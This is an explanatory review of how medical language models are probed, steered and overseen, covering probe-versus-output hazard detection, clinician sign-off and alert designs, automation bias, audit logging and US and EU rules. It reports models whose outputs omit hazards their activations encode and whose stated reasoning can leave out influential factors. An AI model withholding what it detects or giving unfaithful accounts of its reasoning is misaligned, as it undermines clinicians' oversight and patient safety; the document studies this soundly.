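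The paper subtracts the output's detection rate from the probe's AUC and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. Across all 400 cases, the probe was right 96% of the time and the model's output 70%, a gap of 26 points. The program that scored the output also searched for set phrases, so it missed advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better version of the program raised the model's measured detection rate to 73%. Scoring rules made a similar difference in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

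The probe's task may have been easier than it seems. A single physician wrote half the cases for the study, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with only 6% of the real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would therefore be right 80% of the time. The actual probe did much better than that, but its AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, so much of its success may come from vocabulary. Testing it separately on each source would help settle this.

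The team then tried four ways of correcting missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass information through 33,732 named medical concepts. The other three used Qwen. The table gives the best or most informative setting for each.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Change random concepts instead | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
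| Strengthen 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push one layer towards successful cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer along a "truthfulness" direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The truthfulness direction is the average difference between the model's activations for hazards it reported and for hazards it missed. Pushing activations along this direction produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards. Activation patching, which pushes another layer in a similar way, produced a net gain of 11, although the paper concludes that only the truthfulness direction had a net benefit. Both methods worked only at high strength. At low strength, the truthfulness direction and a random one each corrected about as many cases as they made wrong.

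Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. That result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on and ran no random control at that strength. They also don't report how often it caused false alarms, which matters because a direction that makes the model warn about everything would also detect more hazards.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

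The two teams asked different questions and drew opposite conclusions, but their results are closer than that suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked whether steering had any effect beyond chance, and it added at most 2.3 correct answers per hundred. Basu and colleagues asked whether steering would make a model safe. Their best method raised the detection rate from 45% to 56%, a larger gain, but they treat it as a failure because most errors remained.

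The tasks also differ. To steer towards circulatory disease, the researchers had to know that the patient's disease was circulatory. Basu and colleagues steered without such a hint, using the same direction for every case, whether the hazard was an overdose or a prescription problem.

The autoencoders probably explain the complete failure of feature steering in the second study more than differences between the models do, since both teams used Qwen models of similar size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mostly used public autoencoders, and the Qwen versions keep about 100 features active per token. Basu and colleagues had to train their own on only 62,662 tokens, and it was hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 active features per token.

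Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But neither the hazard features nor random ones changed any output, even though the method replaced the activation with an imperfect copy, so the edit may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had a similar problem when a dose that worked in Qwen changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma, about as many as a random direction did. After they scaled the dose to Gemma's larger activations, it changed 118. They recommend always reporting how many answers changed, so that readers can tell a failed intervention from a feature that doesn't matter.

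The first study has the better controls, with held-out notes and random directions for every model. It shows that some disease directions can influence an answer, but not that they explain why the model gave it.

### A feature that responds to wording

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded, which no clinician would count as a reason. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked medical image models 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, then asked each one again in different words. Depending on the model and the images, 3% to 37% of the rewordings changed the answer between yes and no.

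They looked for the cause in 158 such reversals by MedGemma 4B. Autoencoder feature 3818 was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and nearly inactive for "Big heart?" When it was active, the model leaned towards "no". Removing the feature's contribution undid an average of 45% of the shift between yes and no, and fully reversed 23 of the 158 changes. The researchers interpret the feature as representing formality. That fits their examples, but the formal questions also tend to be longer and use more technical words.

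They then tested two remedies on every question in a larger set: setting the feature to zero and rewriting the question in one standard form.

| Remedy | Answers that changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting the feature to zero lowered the rate from 42.4% to 33.8% on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. This is better evidence than the 158 reversals, because the researchers had used those to find the feature.

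Consistent answers aren't necessarily better. On one group of questions, MedGemma 27B changed its answers about half as often as the 4B model, but some of that consistency may come from not using the X-ray. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, 85% of the 27B model's answers stayed the same, compared with 66% for the 4B model.

### Features that change between training runs

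A feature is a weak basis for an explanation if another autoencoder trained on the same model doesn't contain it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an old and small model, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but some reappeared in almost none.

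Other studies found much less agreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 21% of features reappeared across three runs on a small clinical model, and warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features had a unique match in another run on models that included Gemma 3 and Llama. These studies used different models and matching rules, so a developer would have to measure stability for the autoencoder they use.

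The unstable features may be less of a problem than these figures suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like, and that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, they also covered much the same region of the activations in every run, though each run divided it differently. This could be why broad directions are more stable. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on II-Medical-8B, its disease directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with the earlier ones.

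Attribution graphs have a related weakness. Ordinary graphs treat the set of active features as fixed, but many autoencoders keep only the k strongest features, so removing one can let another in. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that this happened in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases in small Pythia models. In one model, ordinary graphs had a median error of 0.739 in predicting how the features would change, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

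Li's corrected graph reduced this error to 0.121, but in a grammar test it predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph did. Predicting the features correctly was evidently not enough to predict the output. The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 for an autoencoder without a fixed k, so the finding may not apply to Anthropic's graphs. It is still a good reason to test a graph by steering the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

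### From a disease group to one drug

The junior doctor wants to know why the model chose fosfomycin over nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. All three treat bladder infections, so a direction for urinary disease would probably be active whichever one the model recommended. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* comes a little closer to an answer by mapping where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. But the map is coarse, and knowing which layers hold information about warfarin doesn't show how the model used it for this patient.

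A researcher would need to find features for the patient's low kidney function and her warfarin, and trace their effect on the name of each drug. The researcher would then suppress the two sets of features separately and together, with random features as a control, and make the corresponding changes in the chart. If the model switched to nitrofurantoin both when the kidney features were suppressed and when the chart showed a normal eGFR, that would be fairly strong evidence that the kidney result mattered. None of these studies has done this for a drug recommendation.

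It would also take a lot of work. Each graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it, plus more time for testing. If the model writes its reasoning first, the drug's name also depends on those earlier words. A graph for the name alone could then trace the choice back to a sentence without explaining why the model wrote that sentence.

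All these methods need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide. Anthropic could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. The European hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own computers could train a probe, but it would need a suitable autoencoder to look for features. A hospital without access to activations can still write its questions in a standard form, or change facts in test cases and compare the answers.

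Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person, which avoids the difficulty of steering. Its value would depend on how common hazards are. If 6% of messages contained a hazard, as in the real patient messages they studied, an alarm that caught 95% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages would produce 57 correct alerts and 47 false ones per thousand messages.

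## Clinician review before an answer is used

When a probe flags a suspicious case, a clinician still has to decide what to do about it. Few hospitals have such a probe, so the clinician who reads the model's answer is often the last check before it affects the patient. The number of errors that clinician catches depends partly on when they see the answer and what appears beside it.

### When the clinician steps in

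A clinician can supervise the model's conversation with a patient as it happens. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over. This catches errors while the patient is still there, but it takes a doctor's time for every conversation.

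With sign-off, the model finishes its drafts and a clinician reads them later. Nothing reaches the patient until the clinician approves it. One clinician can review many cases in a row, but can't easily ask the patient a question that the model missed.

In an alert design, the clinician does the work and the model interrupts only when it detects a likely error. This takes the least time, but the clinician gets no warning about errors the model misses.

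| Design | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can change | What the clinician answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | Can correct it, stop it or take over | The patient's safety during the conversation |
| Sign-off | A finished note and a draft message | Any part of the drafts, and whether to send them | The diagnosis and plan the patient receives |
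| Alert | A warning about the clinician's own entry | The entry, if the clinician agrees | The whole visit, including errors without an alert |

The last column describes professional responsibility, and the law may divide liability differently.

### An interview without advice

Google built g-AMIE, a sign-off system based on AMIE, its experimental model for diagnostic conversations. The "g" stands for guardrails. The system interviews patients but must not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If the woman on warfarin asked which antibiotic she needed, g-AMIE should answer that a physician will decide.

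Three programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash share the work. One takes the history, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Another checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. After the interview, the third writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, what anyone measured or observed, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

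The reviewing physician sees the transcript on the left of the screen, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message but not the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same no-advice rule as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done the interviews, and independent physicians judged the results.

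| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

A grader model scored the diagnoses. Only one evaluator per case judged whether the interview contained advice, although what counts as advice is often debatable. When three raters labelled older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of turns. The evaluators found no g-AMIE reply that definitely contained advice, so the 10% of interviews that failed were all borderline.

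Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and because typing is slow, the saving over a spoken visit could be much smaller. Reviewers also found the work demanding. The system's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of clinicians. They designed the procedure around an AI system, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians usually give advice as they go, and many learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis, so having to withhold their conclusions may have disrupted their thinking. The researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

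### What the reviewers changed

Across all three groups, reviewers thought that about 40% of sections needed a clinically significant edit. They often added tests or more urgent care. They also cut a lot of text from g-AMIE's notes, frequently including the justification for its list of diagnoses. A colleague who later reads such a note sees the diagnoses without the justification. Losing it may matter little if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but it could have pointed the colleague to findings worth checking.

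Reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and left them about the same in 43. Edits improved the diagnoses more often in the control groups, in 20% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of the others.

Part of this may be regression to the mean, because g-AMIE's diagnoses began with higher ratings and had more room to fall. The reviewers and the independent judges may also have disagreed about what makes a good diagnosis. The edits also had benefits that these ratings don't measure. In interviews after the study, the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. In one such error, which could have mattered, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

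Even so, the result shows that a reviewer can do harm as well as good. A simple formula shows when review pays off:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

Here e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and h is the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. Suppose c is 65% and h is 2%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 5.3%. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.7%. Review could still be worthwhile in the second case if the errors it catches are more dangerous than the ones it introduces, but a hospital can't assume that review helps.

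### A hundred real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Because this version told patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their clinician, the researchers had the chats supervised live.

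A supervising physician watched every chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if something in it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors commented in three cases: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care, so we can learn little from it about the patients for whom supervision may matter most.

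Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranked it among the first three in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. But no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases. The clinic had also sent AMIE's list to the treating clinicians before the visit, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on them.

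Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the full record and use AMIE's summary, whereas AMIE had only the chat. With less information, AMIE probably had good reason to consider more diagnoses, which tends to require more tests.

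The handover to clinicians worked less well than the supervision. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system.

The researchers left out AMIE's reasoning, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. When they analysed it later, they found that the model's confidence rose during conversations but was not associated with whether its diagnoses were right. They doubt that physicians would make better diagnoses if they saw this reasoning.

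### Alerts during the visit

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medicines, software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

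Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their decision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

Getting the alerts right took many attempts. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In tests of the new version, red alerts appeared too often for missing details in the patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold. Closing one red alert could also trigger another check and another alert. The team added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

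Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated a random sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These figures come from the period after Penda began coaching its staff to act on the alerts. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

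Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red, but also in 33.6% of visits where it was green. Both figures are rough because the physicians agreed only moderately better than chance about what counted as an error. Still, a clinician who relied on a green alert to rule out errors would have missed many of them.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients did better. Treatment failure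 was rare in both groups, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the tool's group.

The trial also suggests that clinicians trusted good alerts too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5%, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

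### Following wrong advice

The opposite failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

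The physicians with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points. The comparison group also had advice from the model, so the trial can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

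An experiment in pathology comes closer to answering this, because the experts gave their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw the estimate of an AI that reads images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and created 38 new ones. The new errors are about 7% of all the assessments, but the AI was right in many of those, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong. Time pressure did not make these new errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

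Automation bias and distrust of good advice could both help explain why adding a doctor to a model often helps less than expected. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this and later trials, reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

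### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help clinicians spot flaws in its answers. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell when they saw recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the problem.

The visual explanations in that study came from an older kind of AI. Medical language models now usually offer citations, which a physician can read and assess. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physicians saw a reply from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the reply,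 then kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table shows how often they chose the right answer when they and CORA disagreed and one of the two was right.

| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
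| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians usually accepted wrong advice when they thought a citation supported it, but rarely accepted it when they found no support in the citations. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim can make an incorrect answer look well founded.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a citation generously because the answer had already persuaded them. No group saw the answer without citations. The study is therefore good evidence that perceived support and deference are correlated, but weaker evidence that citations cause the deference.

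Asking clinicians for their own judgment before they see the model's answer is a common proposal for preventing automation bias. Every physician in this study gave one, and they still abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Writing down a first answer may help, but it isn't enough. The more certain benefit is that the hospital can see when the model changed a clinician's mind.

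Chanda and colleagues suggest tests of systems that warn when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same subject, and require a specific check before the physician changes an answer. For the woman on warfarin, a guideline that lists fosfomycin is on the right subject but may not cover kidney function as poor as hers.

### Reviewing the warfarin answer

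Suppose the model has read the woman's chart and drafted its recommendation of fosfomycin. The junior doctor could review it as follows:

1. Before opening the reply, the doctor writes down a provisional choice and the facts that limit it. A few words are enough.
2. The doctor looks in the record for her current anticoagulant, her latest eGFR and its date, her allergies and any recent urine culture. The doctor also asks the woman whether she has a fever and what she actually takes.
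3. The doctor opens the reply and compares it with the provisional choice. If they differ, the doctor finds the fact or rule that accounts for the difference before changing their mind, and reads the cited passage to see whether it covers a patient like her.
4. The doctor edits the plan, for example by adding an INR check within a few days and advice on what to do if she develops a fever.
5. The doctor signs or declines to sign. If the kidney result is eight months old, the right response may be to order a new test or call a pharmacist. The software should make "not enough information" as easy to choose as "approve".

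A doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, including any errors that came from the model. Having a clinician review every answer would be too slow, so a hospital might require review only when an answer would start, stop or change a drug, or affect how urgently a patient is treated.

A check that doesn't depend on the model or the doctor would also help. A simple rule in the prescribing software can raise a red alert whenever anyone orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient with an active warfarin prescription. A language model could handle less predictable problems, such as a note that mentions a rash after an earlier course of the antibiotic.

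### When review becomes a formality

The easiest sign of poor review to measure is how quickly clinicians approve answers. A 300-word reply takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so a doctor who approves such replies in ten seconds isn't reading them in full. A hospital should also check how often clinicians don't open the documents, as happened with AMIE's summaries in Boston.

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last alert was still red. The software also ran in the background for a comparison group of clinicians, who did not see its alerts. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda improved the software and began coaching, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

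A clinician could get a perfect score on this measure by obeying every alert, including the few that are unsafe. Penda showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, which could encourage this. A hospital that copies the method should also have someone review a sample of the alerts that clinicians followed.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. A reviewer who approves 98% of answers may be careless, or the answers may be good. It is more suspicious if reviewers only ever shorten or reword answers, but that could still have an innocent explanation.

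The hospital can settle the question by planting errors. Staff add fictional patients to the review queue, some with a dangerous mistake in the draft and some with a correct draft. They make sure that nothing from these cases can reach a real patient. The share of mistakes that reviewers correct estimates c in the formula above, and the share of correct drafts that they spoil estimates h. With too few cases, these estimates are imprecise. If reviewers catch 13 of 20 planted errors, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

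If reviewers catch too few errors, the hospital can give them fewer cases, show them less text per case, or stop using the model for that kind of question. Telling them to be more careful will probably not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the model's errors still lowered their scores.

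## Records that let an answer be audited later

Staff who plant an error in a draft know in advance what is wrong with it. But when a patient bleeds after a doctor follows a model's advice, the hospital has to work out what happened, perhaps months later, when the chart has new entries and the vendor has replaced the model. It can do this only if software stored the details when the model gave the advice.

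### What to store

An auditor needs the doctor's exact words, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every question), the patient data and the retrieved passages. Charts and guideline web pages change, so links to them are not enough. Software can keep a full copy of each text, along with the document's version number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a recovered document is the original, but not to restore a lost one.

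The record should also list what the software found and left out. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, the hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own computers. For each question, the software gives the model up to 20 hospital documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters, and the ten most recent documents from a regional network. A note outside those limits never reaches the model, and a list of only the supplied documents wouldn't show that the note existed.

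The settings include the model's version, whether it wrote reasoning first, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. After the answer, the record lists the clinician's edits and the final action separately, because a doctor can approve a reply and then prescribe something else.

### A record of the warfarin answer

Suppose the junior doctor asked about the 74-year-old woman on 6 June 2026, three months after her cardiologist replaced warfarin with apixaban. The record might read:

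| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and user | 6 June 2026, 14:10, junior doctor |
| Versions | Model 5.1, system prompt 14, document collection of 1 June |
| Question | "Which antibiotic for her bladder infection? I was thinking of fosfomycin." |
| Patient data supplied | Age 74; general practitioner's note, 14 May 2024 ("Takes warfarin"); eGFR 28, 6 October 2025 |
| Found but not supplied | Cardiologist's note, 10 March 2026 (over the length limit) |
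| Passages retrieved | Bactrim label, 2024; British nitrofurantoin notice, 2014; NICE guideline (copy stored) |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 4417, reasoning on |
| Output | Avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (warfarin) and nitrofurantoin (eGFR 28). Give fosfomycin 3 g once. Check INR. (Full text and reasoning stored) |
| Sources opened | British nitrofurantoin notice |
| Edits | "Warfarin" changed to "apixaban"; INR check deleted; new kidney test added |
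| Final action | Fosfomycin 3 g prescribed and eGFR ordered, 14:21 |

This record shows that the mistake about warfarin happened because the length limit cut off the newer note about her anticoagulant, and the model repeated the only one it had. The remedy is to have the software prioritize recent entries about medicines. If the record showed that the model received the cardiologist's note but did not use it, a change to the retrieval software might not help. The edits also show that the doctor caught the mistake.

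The record contains the kidney result, the note about warfarin and the doctor's own suggestion. Any one of these could have led the model to choose fosfomycin, so the record isn't enough to establish why it did. The stored reasoning contains only what the model wrote, and the model may have left out the doctor's suggestion even if that suggestion determined the answer.

### Why a rerun may give another answer

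An auditor could ask the model the stored question again but might get a different drug, such as pivmecillinam, because at a temperature above zero the software picks at random among the likely tokens. Storing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, helps the auditor reproduce them.

Even at a temperature of zero, when software always takes the most likely token, the answer can change between runs. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and the Brussels server handles up to 50 at once. If two drug names are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later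 word then depends on that choice.

A rerun may also use different inputs without anyone noticing. The Brussels software always gives the model the current date. If an auditor reran the June question in December without restoring the old date, the kidney result would appear 14 months old instead of eight.

A single rerun is weak evidence. If the model recommends fosfomycin in 19 of 20 reruns, the original answer was typical, and another 20 without the doctor's remark would show whether the remark affects the answer. These reruns show how that version of the model tends to behave, which is the closest an ordinary hospital can get to finding what caused one past answer. The hospital needs the old version to do this. It can save the weights if it runs its own model, but if it rents one, it depends on the vendor to keep that version available.

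### The US test for software that is not a device

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check an answer also affects whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four criteria:

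- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

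The FDA (2026) issued its current guidance on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. The guidance is not binding but explains how the agency interprets the law. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, so an answer that uses the woman's eGFR can meet the first two criteria. A specific treatment directive fails the third. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether fosfomycin is this woman's only appropriate option, so a ranked list with reasons would fit the third criterion better.

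For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how they built and validated the software. Each output should also identify missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth and left "time critical" undefined. This is a problem for a general assistant, since a doctor can ask it about both routine and urgent cases, such as a bladder infection and sepsis.

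### Reviewing the basis without knowing the cause

The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence for it or whatever led the software to it. The FDA's guidance uses both meanings. The agency accepts complex and proprietary AI if clinicians get a plain description of the general approach and the sources. But its example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't tell which key variables influenced the recommendation. A language model can list such variables, but tests of stated reasoning have found lists that omit influential ones. The agency suggests usability testing in some cases, which would show whether doctors understand the list but not whether it is accurate.

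A model that can't explain itself faithfully can probably still meet the criterion if a doctor can rebuild the argument from the evidence. With the kidney result, the medicine list and the guidelines, the junior doctor can decide about fosfomycin without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. Rebuilding the argument is much harder if a model ranks treatments using patterns in its training data that no source states. A vendor that offers only a chain of thought as the basis for an answer has a weak case. The case is stronger if the vendor has changed the inputs and shown that the model's stated reasons usually match the effects on its answers.

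The statute also requires only that the software be intended to let doctors review the basis for its answers, even if they never do so. The "Sources opened" field in the audit record gives some evidence of whether they review it.

### Transparency rules for US health records

Separate rules cover certified health-record software, which nearly all US hospitals use. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, required this software to support "source attributes", a kind of model card with facts about each decision-support tool. The federal health IT office, ONC, has withdrawn that requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, HTI-5 also removes the risk-management requirements for these tools. The old requirements formally remain until HTI-5 takes effect on December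 28, 2026.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

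Source attributes describe a tool in general, so they could not show what a model received about a particular patient. The feedback data required by another part of HTI-1 come closer to an audit record. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what certified software must be able to export: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and the user's comments. HTI-5 keeps this requirement for "evidence-based" tools. A language model would probably count as "predictive" instead, because it learns from training data, so a US hospital that wants a full record of each answer should require it in the contract.

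### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify what to record about a medical answer, and a patient may complain long after six months, so a hospital has reason to record more and keep it longer.

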